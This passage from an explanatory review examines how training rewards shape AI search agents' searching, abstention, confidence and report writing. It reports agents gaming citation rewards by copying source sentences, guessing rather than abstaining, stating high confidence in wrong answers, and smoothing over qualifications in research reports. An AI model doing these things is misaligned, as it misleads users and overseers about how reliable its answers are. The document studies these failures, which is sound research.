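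This problem probably had little effect on SAAS's measured accuracy, because the agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, where a second page seldom corrects the first. Confirming an answer is more useful on the open web, where pages are less reliable and more likely to contradict each other.

### How partial credit affects whether runs finish

Seemingly minor details of a reward can also determine whether an agent answers at all. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model under three different rewards, using three random seeds for each and keeping everything else the same.

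One reward was Search-R1's exact match. Another gave partial credit for words that the agent's answer shared with the reference answer, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "14 September 2019" and the agent answers "September 2019", *P* is 1, *R* is 2/3, and the score is 0.8. The rest of the reward was the same, except that an answer with no matching words still earned 0.1 if it was in the right format.

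| Reward | Exact matches | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 27.1% | 22.8% |
| Partial credit | 30.5% | 12.7% |
| Partial credit with a 0.1 minimum for correct format | 30.7% | 5.0% |

The exact-match figures cover seven benchmarks, and the unfinished runs come from the four whose questions require several linked facts. The model scored 9.2% before training, and all three rewards raised that score a lot, though the exact-match reward raised it the least.

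Most of that deficit seems to come from runs that never reached an answer. Two searches was the most successful number under every reward, and among finished runs with two searches, the agent trained on exact matches was slightly more accurate than the others. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because a different set of runs finished under each reward.

Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in how GRPO calculates advantages. A small model rarely gets an exact match, so all five of its attempts at a question often score 0. When the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With partial credit, some wrong answers score higher than others, so the model can still learn from them. The researchers didn't record how often all the attempts had the same score, so they couldn't test this explanation directly.

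Exact matching also gives the agent little incentive to finish, because a wrong answer scores 0, the same as a run that the harness cuts off at 8,192 tokens. With partial credit, a finished answer will often score above 0. In the longest training run with plain partial credit, the agent went from 6.6 tool calls per question to 3.4, although the reward had no length term. In the corresponding run with exact matching, the agent ended at 6.2 calls.

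Partial credit can reward wrong answers. "15 September 2019" scores 0.67 when the correct date is 14 September 2019, because two of the three words match. The 0.1 minimum also rewards a properly formatted guess, which gives the agent a reason to answer when it should abstain. In one set of training runs, the reward with this minimum produced the highest training scores but the lowest share of exact matches, by about one percentage point.

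The ranking of the rewards is tentative. When the researchers compared the runs over the same training period, exact matching came last for all three seeds. If the rewards made no difference, a particular reward would come last for all three seeds about 4% of the time, and some reward would do so about 11% of the time. When the researchers let some runs continue longer, exact matching came last for only two of the three seeds.

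Jayadas and colleagues also cite an experiment with models of 3 billion parameters or more in which partial credit did worse than exact matching because the agent stopped giving final answers. So we can't say that partial credit generally helps agents finish. Both results show that a small change in the reward can greatly affect how often agents finish.

### Learning when to stop

Training on outcomes can also make an agent search less. In *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026), the software company Databricks trained an agent to search fixed collections of documents. The researchers started with GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that often kept searching without settling on an answer, and trained it in two rounds on questions that another agent had generated from the documents.

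To see how training changed when the agent stopped searching, the researchers looked at 87 BrowseComp-Plus questions for which the original model and both trained versions had found all the necessary documents. The average number of searches fell from 91 to 52 after the first round of training and 32 after the second, while accuracy rose from 53% to 64% and then 71%. Most of the reduction was in searches made after the agent had found all these documents. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, such searches fell from 134 to about 57.

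This result may differ from the finding that outcome rewards cause too much searching because the models in the two experiments started with very different habits. Tang and colleagues' small model still answered some questions without searching, so it could gain accuracy by searching more. GLM 4.5 Air often reached its 200-step limit or ran out of context, so it could gain accuracy by answering sooner. Outcome rewards probably push an agent towards whatever amount of searching gives it the most right answers within its limits, though neither study was designed to test this.

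KARL also learned to answer without checking everything. On a question with five clues, GLM 4.5 Air used all 200 steps trying to confirm every clue and never answered. KARL answered after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another, with one clue still unconfirmed. Stopping early is sensible if further searches are unlikely to help, but a user would want to know that the answer wasn't fully confirmed.

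On another question, KARL stopped too soon because the reasoning was hard. The answer required arithmetic with sports statistics that were already in its search results. KARL kept searching for a ready-made total instead of calculating one, then stopped after 13 queries without answering.

When the researchers sorted runs by type of behaviour, they also found that KARL gave up early more often than GLM 4.5 Air. They suggest that KARL may have learned to associate short runs with right answers. That would be an easy mistake to learn, since successful runs tend to be shorter. Giving up also doesn't lower the agent's reward on a question it would have got wrong anyway.

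After training, KARL still searched for a long time on at least one hard question, finding the right answer at step 155. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up on the same question after 25 steps, and GLM 4.5 Air used all 200 steps without success. These individual cases don't show how often such behaviour occurs. The researchers also compared the agent before and after training, not under two different rewards, so some of the changes may come from the training questions or from the practice it got in summarising its own history during training, rather than from the reward.

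### Rewarding good reports and citations

Matching a reference answer doesn't work for a long report, because there are many ways to write a good one. Developers can instead use a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used rubrics to train the 8-billion-parameter research agent of that name. A language model judges how fully a report meets each criterion, giving 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

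*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*j*ₖ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k* and *j*ₖ is the judge's mark. Criteria for bad behaviour have negative weights. Suppose a rubric for a report on the Orrisby bridge gives 2 points for stating the final cost, 1 for explaining that £2.1 million was only a budget, and −1 for copying long passages. A report that states the final cost, gets half marks for explaining the budget and copies long passages scores (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0.5. Without the copying, it would score 0.83.

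A fixed rubric can miss facts its writer didn't know and tricks its writer didn't expect. Shao and colleagues therefore had a language model search the web before writing the first criteria for most questions, then add more during training. To add criteria, the model read several of the agent's reports on the same question, along with the search results behind them, and wrote new criteria for their strengths and weaknesses. The software dropped any criterion that gave all the reports the same score, since GRPO can't learn from identical scores, and kept the ones whose scores varied most.

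DR Tulu first learned by imitating research runs written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning with the changing rubrics then raised its average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Its largest gain, from 72.3 to 88.3, was on a test of scientific literature reviews that also grades citations.

The source of the rubrics also affected scores. In a shorter test with fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 when the criteria came from a web search, to 55.6 when a model wrote them from memory, and to 54.8 when every question shared the same general criteria. In a separate comparison, letting the rubrics change during training raised scores by up to 2 points more than keeping the search-based ones fixed.

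These benchmarks also use rubrics, so the agent may have learned partly to write the kind of report that rubric-based judges score highly. Its average score on short factual questions also rose, from 58.0% to 61.3%, even though this stage of training used only long-form tasks. That is better evidence that its research improved as well as its writing.

The training also included a separate reward for citations that support relevant claims. Shao and colleagues tested its effect by splitting one training run into two branches, with and without this reward. The branches performed similarly, so they conclude that the rubrics produced the gains. However, the branches shared their earlier training, so the test may understate how much a citation reward helps when the agent is first learning to cite.

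Rewarding citations can also encourage an agent to game the score by copying sentences word for word from its sources. Its citations will then match its claims almost perfectly, even if the report explains very little. Shao and colleagues give this as an example of gaming that their changing rubrics can catch, because the model that writes the criteria can detect the copying and add a criterion against it.

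This defence works only for tricks that the rubric writer notices and the judge can detect. The researchers also found that a higher reward during training didn't always mean a higher benchmark score. Using a much weaker model as both rubric writer and judge made a surprisingly small difference: the average gain after 1,000 steps was 4.4 points instead of 5.7. The method therefore doesn't seem to need a leading model to write its criteria, but a weak judge may be easier to fool if training continues for longer.

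### What this implies about commercial agents

Companies have published too little about how they train current commercial agents for us to trace particular habits to particular rewards. WebGPT is too old to show how OpenAI trains its agents now. The other experiments mostly used models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, and in several, the models searched only a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

It is hard to infer an agent's training rewards from its behaviour, because different causes can produce the same behaviour. GPT-5-mini's premature stops, for example, could come from a penalty on tool calls, from training under a tight token limit, or from a learned association between short runs and right answers, which the researchers suspect in KARL's case. Frequent searching could come from an outcome reward that doesn't penalise searches or from a system prompt that tells the model to search.

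Outsiders can test some of these explanations by changing the instructions or raising the limits. If the habit persists, training becomes a more likely cause, but the test doesn't show which part of training caused it. A company could find out by training two copies of the same model with different rewards and comparing their searches. The results with small models can help it choose which rewards to test, but they aren't a reliable guide to what a much larger model will learn, since partial credit had opposite effects in two experiments.

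## Overconfident answers and the choice to abstain

Rewarding right answers doesn't necessarily teach an agent to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a user asks for the final cost of the Orrisby bridge repair, but the agent finds only the £2.1 million budget. The agent could be overconfident in three ways. It could state too high a probability, such as 90% for an answer that is probably wrong. It could use an assured tone, writing "The repair cost £2.1 million" without a probability or a qualification. Or it could fail to abstain, giving a figure instead of saying that it couldn't find the final cost.

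An agent can state its confidence accurately and still answer when it should abstain. If it gives a figure of £2.1 million and says it is only 30% sure, that probability may be accurate, but a user who needs a reliable figure would have been better off with no answer.

### Measuring stated confidence

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

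ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, and *N* is the total. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 |

ECE = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12

A low ECE doesn't make stated confidence useful. This agent got 66 answers right, so if it had stated 66% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but a user couldn't have told which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The agent in the table scores about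 0.55.

### Whether searching makes agents overconfident

OpenAI's BrowseComp paper (2025) was among the first to report that models with search tools had higher calibration errors than models without them, according to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Xuan and colleagues tested this on a single model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen. They had it answer from memory, then prompted it to search, then trained it to search with Search-R1's method. They compared its stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

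| Questions | Setting | Right answers | Confidence on questions wrong in every setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | From memory | 15.5% | 87.9% |
| Natural Questions | Prompted to search | 34.3% | 90.1% |
| Natural Questions | Trained to search | 43.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | From memory | 18.7% | 85.9% |
| HotpotQA | Prompted to search | 22.4% | 91.1% |
| HotpotQA | Trained to search | 27.4% | 96.7% |

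With search, the model became more confident in its wrong answers. The researchers conclude that search makes agents severely overconfident, but the last column leaves out every question that searching helped the model answer, so it doesn't show that confidence rose more than accuracy.

We can roughly estimate the model's overconfidence when answering from memory by assuming it was about as confident on all the questions as on those in the last column. On that assumption, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points on Natural Questions and 67 points on HotpotQA. After training to search, its ECE was 0.528 on Natural Questions and 0.699 on HotpotQA. Its overconfidence therefore probably fell by about 20 points on Natural Questions and changed little on HotpotQA, where searching improved accuracy much less.

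A better search tool can also reduce overconfidence by making more of the confident answers right. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the trained model got 34.8% right when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.610. With live web search, it got 76.2% right, so its average confidence could have exceeded its accuracy by at most 23.8 points.

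Tools that run code had the opposite effect on confidence. On difficult mathematics problems, training the model to use such a tool lowered its confidence on questions it always got wrong, from 96.8% to 86.8% on one test. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something. They suggest an agent may then mistake finding a page for finding the answer. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

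The effect of search also depends on the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026) tested agents on forecasting and found that search helped with economics and sports but often made no difference or did harm in politics and in science and technology. Xuan and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect they found could be quite different in leading agents. But in the Synthetic Web experiment, larger models also stayed confident when a false article misled them.

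### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models give false answers partly because of how developers grade them:

1. Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0.
2. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, it scores *p* on average by answering and 0 by abstaining.
3. Answering is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever *p* is above zero.
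4. Most of the benchmarks that developers care about use this kind of grading.
5. Developers choose and adjust models to do well on these benchmarks.
6. Development therefore favours models that guess.

The first three steps are arithmetic, and they hold whether or not the model can search. If a council never published the final cost of a bridge repair, an agent will still score more on average by guessing than by admitting it found nothing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, says that some questions will remain unanswerable however well a model searches.

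For the fourth step, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine used right-or-wrong grading. The tenth scores answers on a scale, but may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains false claims.

The claim that benchmark scores determine what developers build is harder to establish. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later, peer-reviewed version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a larger set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, so a company can accept a slightly lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer errors.

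An outcome reward trains a search agent directly on whether its answers are right or wrong. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ReSearch, a version trained with this kind of reward. They told both models to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. On 80 questions, the share of these replies fell from 18.75% to 3.65% after training, while accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%.

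Liu and colleagues describe this as the model losing awareness of its limits. We estimate from the percentages that the trained model abstained about 12 fewer times, gave 8 more right answers and gave 4 more wrong ones. That is an improvement unless a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good. The sample is small, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers.

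### How a penalty changes the value of searching

One remedy is to subtract a penalty *L* for each wrong answer and give zero for abstaining. The average score for answering is then

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, answering is better than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

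A penalty for wrong answers can also make searching more valuable. Suppose an agent has a 0.7 chance of answering correctly, and one more search would raise that to 0.9 by letting the agent correct some mistakes.

| Grading | Best score before the search | Best score after the search | Value of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.7 by answering | 0.9 by answering | 0.2 |
| Penalty of 3 | 0 by abstaining | 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 by answering | 0.6 |

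With the penalty, the agent should abstain if it hasn't searched, because answering would score 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 on average. The search is worth three times as much because it turns a question the agent should abstain on into one it should answer.

A penalty for wrong answers can make a search worthwhile even when the search never changes the agent's best answer, because it can show the agent when to abstain. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of being right, and opening another page is equally likely to raise that to 100% or lower it to 60%. Under right-or-wrong grading, the agent scores 0.8 on average whether or not it opens the page, so opening it gains nothing. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and abstaining scores zero, the agent averages 0.2 by answering without opening the page. If it opens the page, then answers when the chance rises and abstains when it falls, it averages 0.5.

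Kalai and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They report that GPT-5-mini becomes more accurate than o4-mini under open rubrics, so it could have answered at least some of the questions on which it earlier abstained.

### The cost of abstaining too often

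An agent that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, and even a sensible rule for abstaining will withhold some right answers. Kalai and colleagues tested one such rule on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The rule reduced the number of both wrong and right answers.

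The right penalty also depends on the user. Someone curious about the bridge may prefer a rough figure, while an accountant checking the council's spending may need the audited cost or no answer. A developer can choose a penalty for a benchmark, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that no single penalty suits every user.

Often the best reply is a partial answer rather than a guess or a refusal. For example, the agent could say that the 2018 budget was £2.1 million and that it couldn't find the final cost. A grader that uses only the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" can't properly reward this, and the researchers accept that the categories are incomplete.

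A more serious problem is that an agent can't apply a confidence threshold unless it can roughly estimate its chance of being right. The 3-billion-parameter agent trained to search had an AUROC of only 0.60 on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. It stated confidence above 90% even on questions it got wrong, so telling it to answer only when it was more than 75% sure would have filtered out few mistakes. Some agents do better on some questions, and one 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.87 on SimpleQA Verified. For the others, a penalty in the instructions probably isn't enough, and training would also have to improve their confidence estimates.

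### Training agents to abstain

The simplest approach is to give a fixed reward for abstaining, between the 0 for a wrong answer and the 1 for a right one. In theory, a reward of 0.05 makes an agent abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model that hadn't yet learned to search well. It abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly, while a model trained without this reward got 49.3% right.

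As with Tang and colleagues' penalty for every search, the easy option earned more reward before the agent had learned to find answers. When the model was first trained to imitate 5,000 research runs by gpt-oss-120b, a fixed reward for abstaining no longer made it abstain on everything, but it still lost a fair number of right answers.

Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward separately for each question. They estimate how often an earlier version of the model answers it correctly, *p*, and start from

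reward for abstaining = 1 − *p*^γ

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly training encourages the agent to answer. At γ = 0.2, abstaining earns a reward of about 0.37 on a question the model gets right 10% of the time and 0.02 on one it gets right 90% of the time. The method also lowers the reward when the model abstains more than expected during training and raises it when the model abstains less.

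The table shows average results on three sets of questions for models that began with imitation.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed reward of 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Reward set by question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Reward set by question, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

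With γ = 0.2, the agent's share of wrong answers was 15.7 points lower than that of the agent with no abstention reward, and its share of right answers was only 2.3 points lower. The fixed reward of 0.2 reduced wrong answers by about as much, but it also reduced right answers by 6.4 points. The researchers chose γ = 0.2 as the best setting from these same results, so its advantage could be a little smaller on new questions.

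Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had much less predictable effects. When they made up 30% of the data, the model that began without imitation abstained on 52.2% of test questions, while the model that began with imitation abstained on only 1.8%.

In BAPO, Liu and colleagues have the agent attempt each question eight times and give a reward of 0.5 for abstaining only if none of the attempts is right. This reward is mostly off until accuracy stops improving. It also stays off for questions on which the attempts give many different answers, since the agent may still be exploring. They tested each part's contribution using a 3-billion-parameter model.

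| Training | Right | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 45.1% | 0% | 45.1% |
| Always 0.5 for abstaining | 30.6% | 53.1% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 only when all attempts fail, from the start | 37.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% |
| BAPO | 44.8% | 16.8% | 52.8% |

The agent with the fixed reward did best on the questions it answered, but it answered fewer than half of all the questions. BAPO kept nearly all the right answers and turned many wrong ones into abstentions. The timing of the reward mattered a lot, as did the timing of Tang and colleagues' search penalties.

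To check whether the abstentions were sensible, Liu and colleagues gave the same questions to a model trained only on correctness. The 7-billion-parameter model failed in all five attempts on 76.7% of the questions on which the BAPO agent abstained. It failed on about 48% of all questions with one attempt, so the BAPO agent was not abstaining at random. But the BAPO agent also abstained on many questions that a similar model could solve.

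Both methods have been tested only on Wikipedia questions with known answers. On the live web, an agent also has to recognise when nobody has answered a question or when pages contradict each other. These experiments don't show how well the training works in those cases.

### Training agents to state their confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention, Xuan and colleagues trained agents to attach an accurate confidence to each answer. One reward they tried subtracts a penalty based on the squared difference between the stated confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, and the result:

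reward = *c* − λ(*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, right and wrong answers both score 0 when given with zero confidence, which weakens the incentive to attempt hard questions. An agent that has a 10% chance of being right and states 10% confidence scores 0.01 on average, compared with 0.07 when λ = 1/3.

A third reward always scores right answers above wrong ones. A right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, and the agent's confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. The results below are for the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions.

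| Reward | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1's original reward | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Squared penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Squared penalty, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Right and wrong kept apart | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The best-calibrated agent was also the least accurate, and was wrong nearly four times out of five. Keeping the rewards separate preserved accuracy and reduced the calibration error, but an ECE of 0.303 is still large. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same reward raised accuracy from 61.1% to 69.3% and lowered the ECE from 0.363 to 0.238, so better calibration doesn't always reduce accuracy.

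### Smoothing over qualifications in reports

Long reports usually don't state probabilities, so readers have to judge a report's certainty from its wording. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, study conclusions that are stronger or broader than the evidence behind them. They call a claim smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, and some of that evidence supports at least part of the claim, but the evidence as a whole doesn't justify it.

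Suppose a report on old bridges cites four town councils. Grants paid for most of the repairs in two towns, half in the third and none in the fourth. "Small towns can rely on grants to repair their bridges" would be a smoothed claim. A citation to either of the first two councils might still pass a check for citation support, because the problem is that the sentence leaves out the other two towns.

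To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues use language models to extract a report's main conclusions and search all its cited documents for relevant evidence. One model looks for support, and another looks for limits, conditions and contradictions. The evidence is grouped by topic, and a further model scores each claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe.

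The table shows results for up to 65 reports per system on ResearcherBench, one of four sets of research questions. QUEST is an open research agent.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
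| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

In one of the worst cases, a report on training models across several institutions claimed that a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the cited evidence, the technique reduces the problem, but performance still falls as the data become more varied, and privacy attacks remain possible.

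The exact percentages depend on a fairly subjective judgment. Two people who scored the same 73 claims gave the same score 58% of the time, and the scoring model matched one of them 56% of the time. That person agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more, so the table may overstate how many claims are materially misleading. Subjective scoring is a harder way to explain the large gap between Gemini and the GPT-5.6 models. Gemini also cites more documents, which gives the model looking for contradictions more material, although within each system, reports with more documents didn't have noticeably more smoothing.

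Agents may leave out qualifications because they never read them. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Singha Roy and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each model the full text of the pages its first report had cited, instructions to match its claims to the evidence, or both.

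| Condition | Luna: claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Instructions only | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents only | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Both | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Either change alone helped somewhat, but together they removed more than half of the claims that left out important qualifications. An instruction to mention limitations is more useful when the agent has the pages that describe them. The new reports contained slightly fewer main claims and were longer, so they take more time to read. The scoring focuses on missing qualifications, so it probably wouldn't detect a report that hedged conclusions its sources firmly supported.
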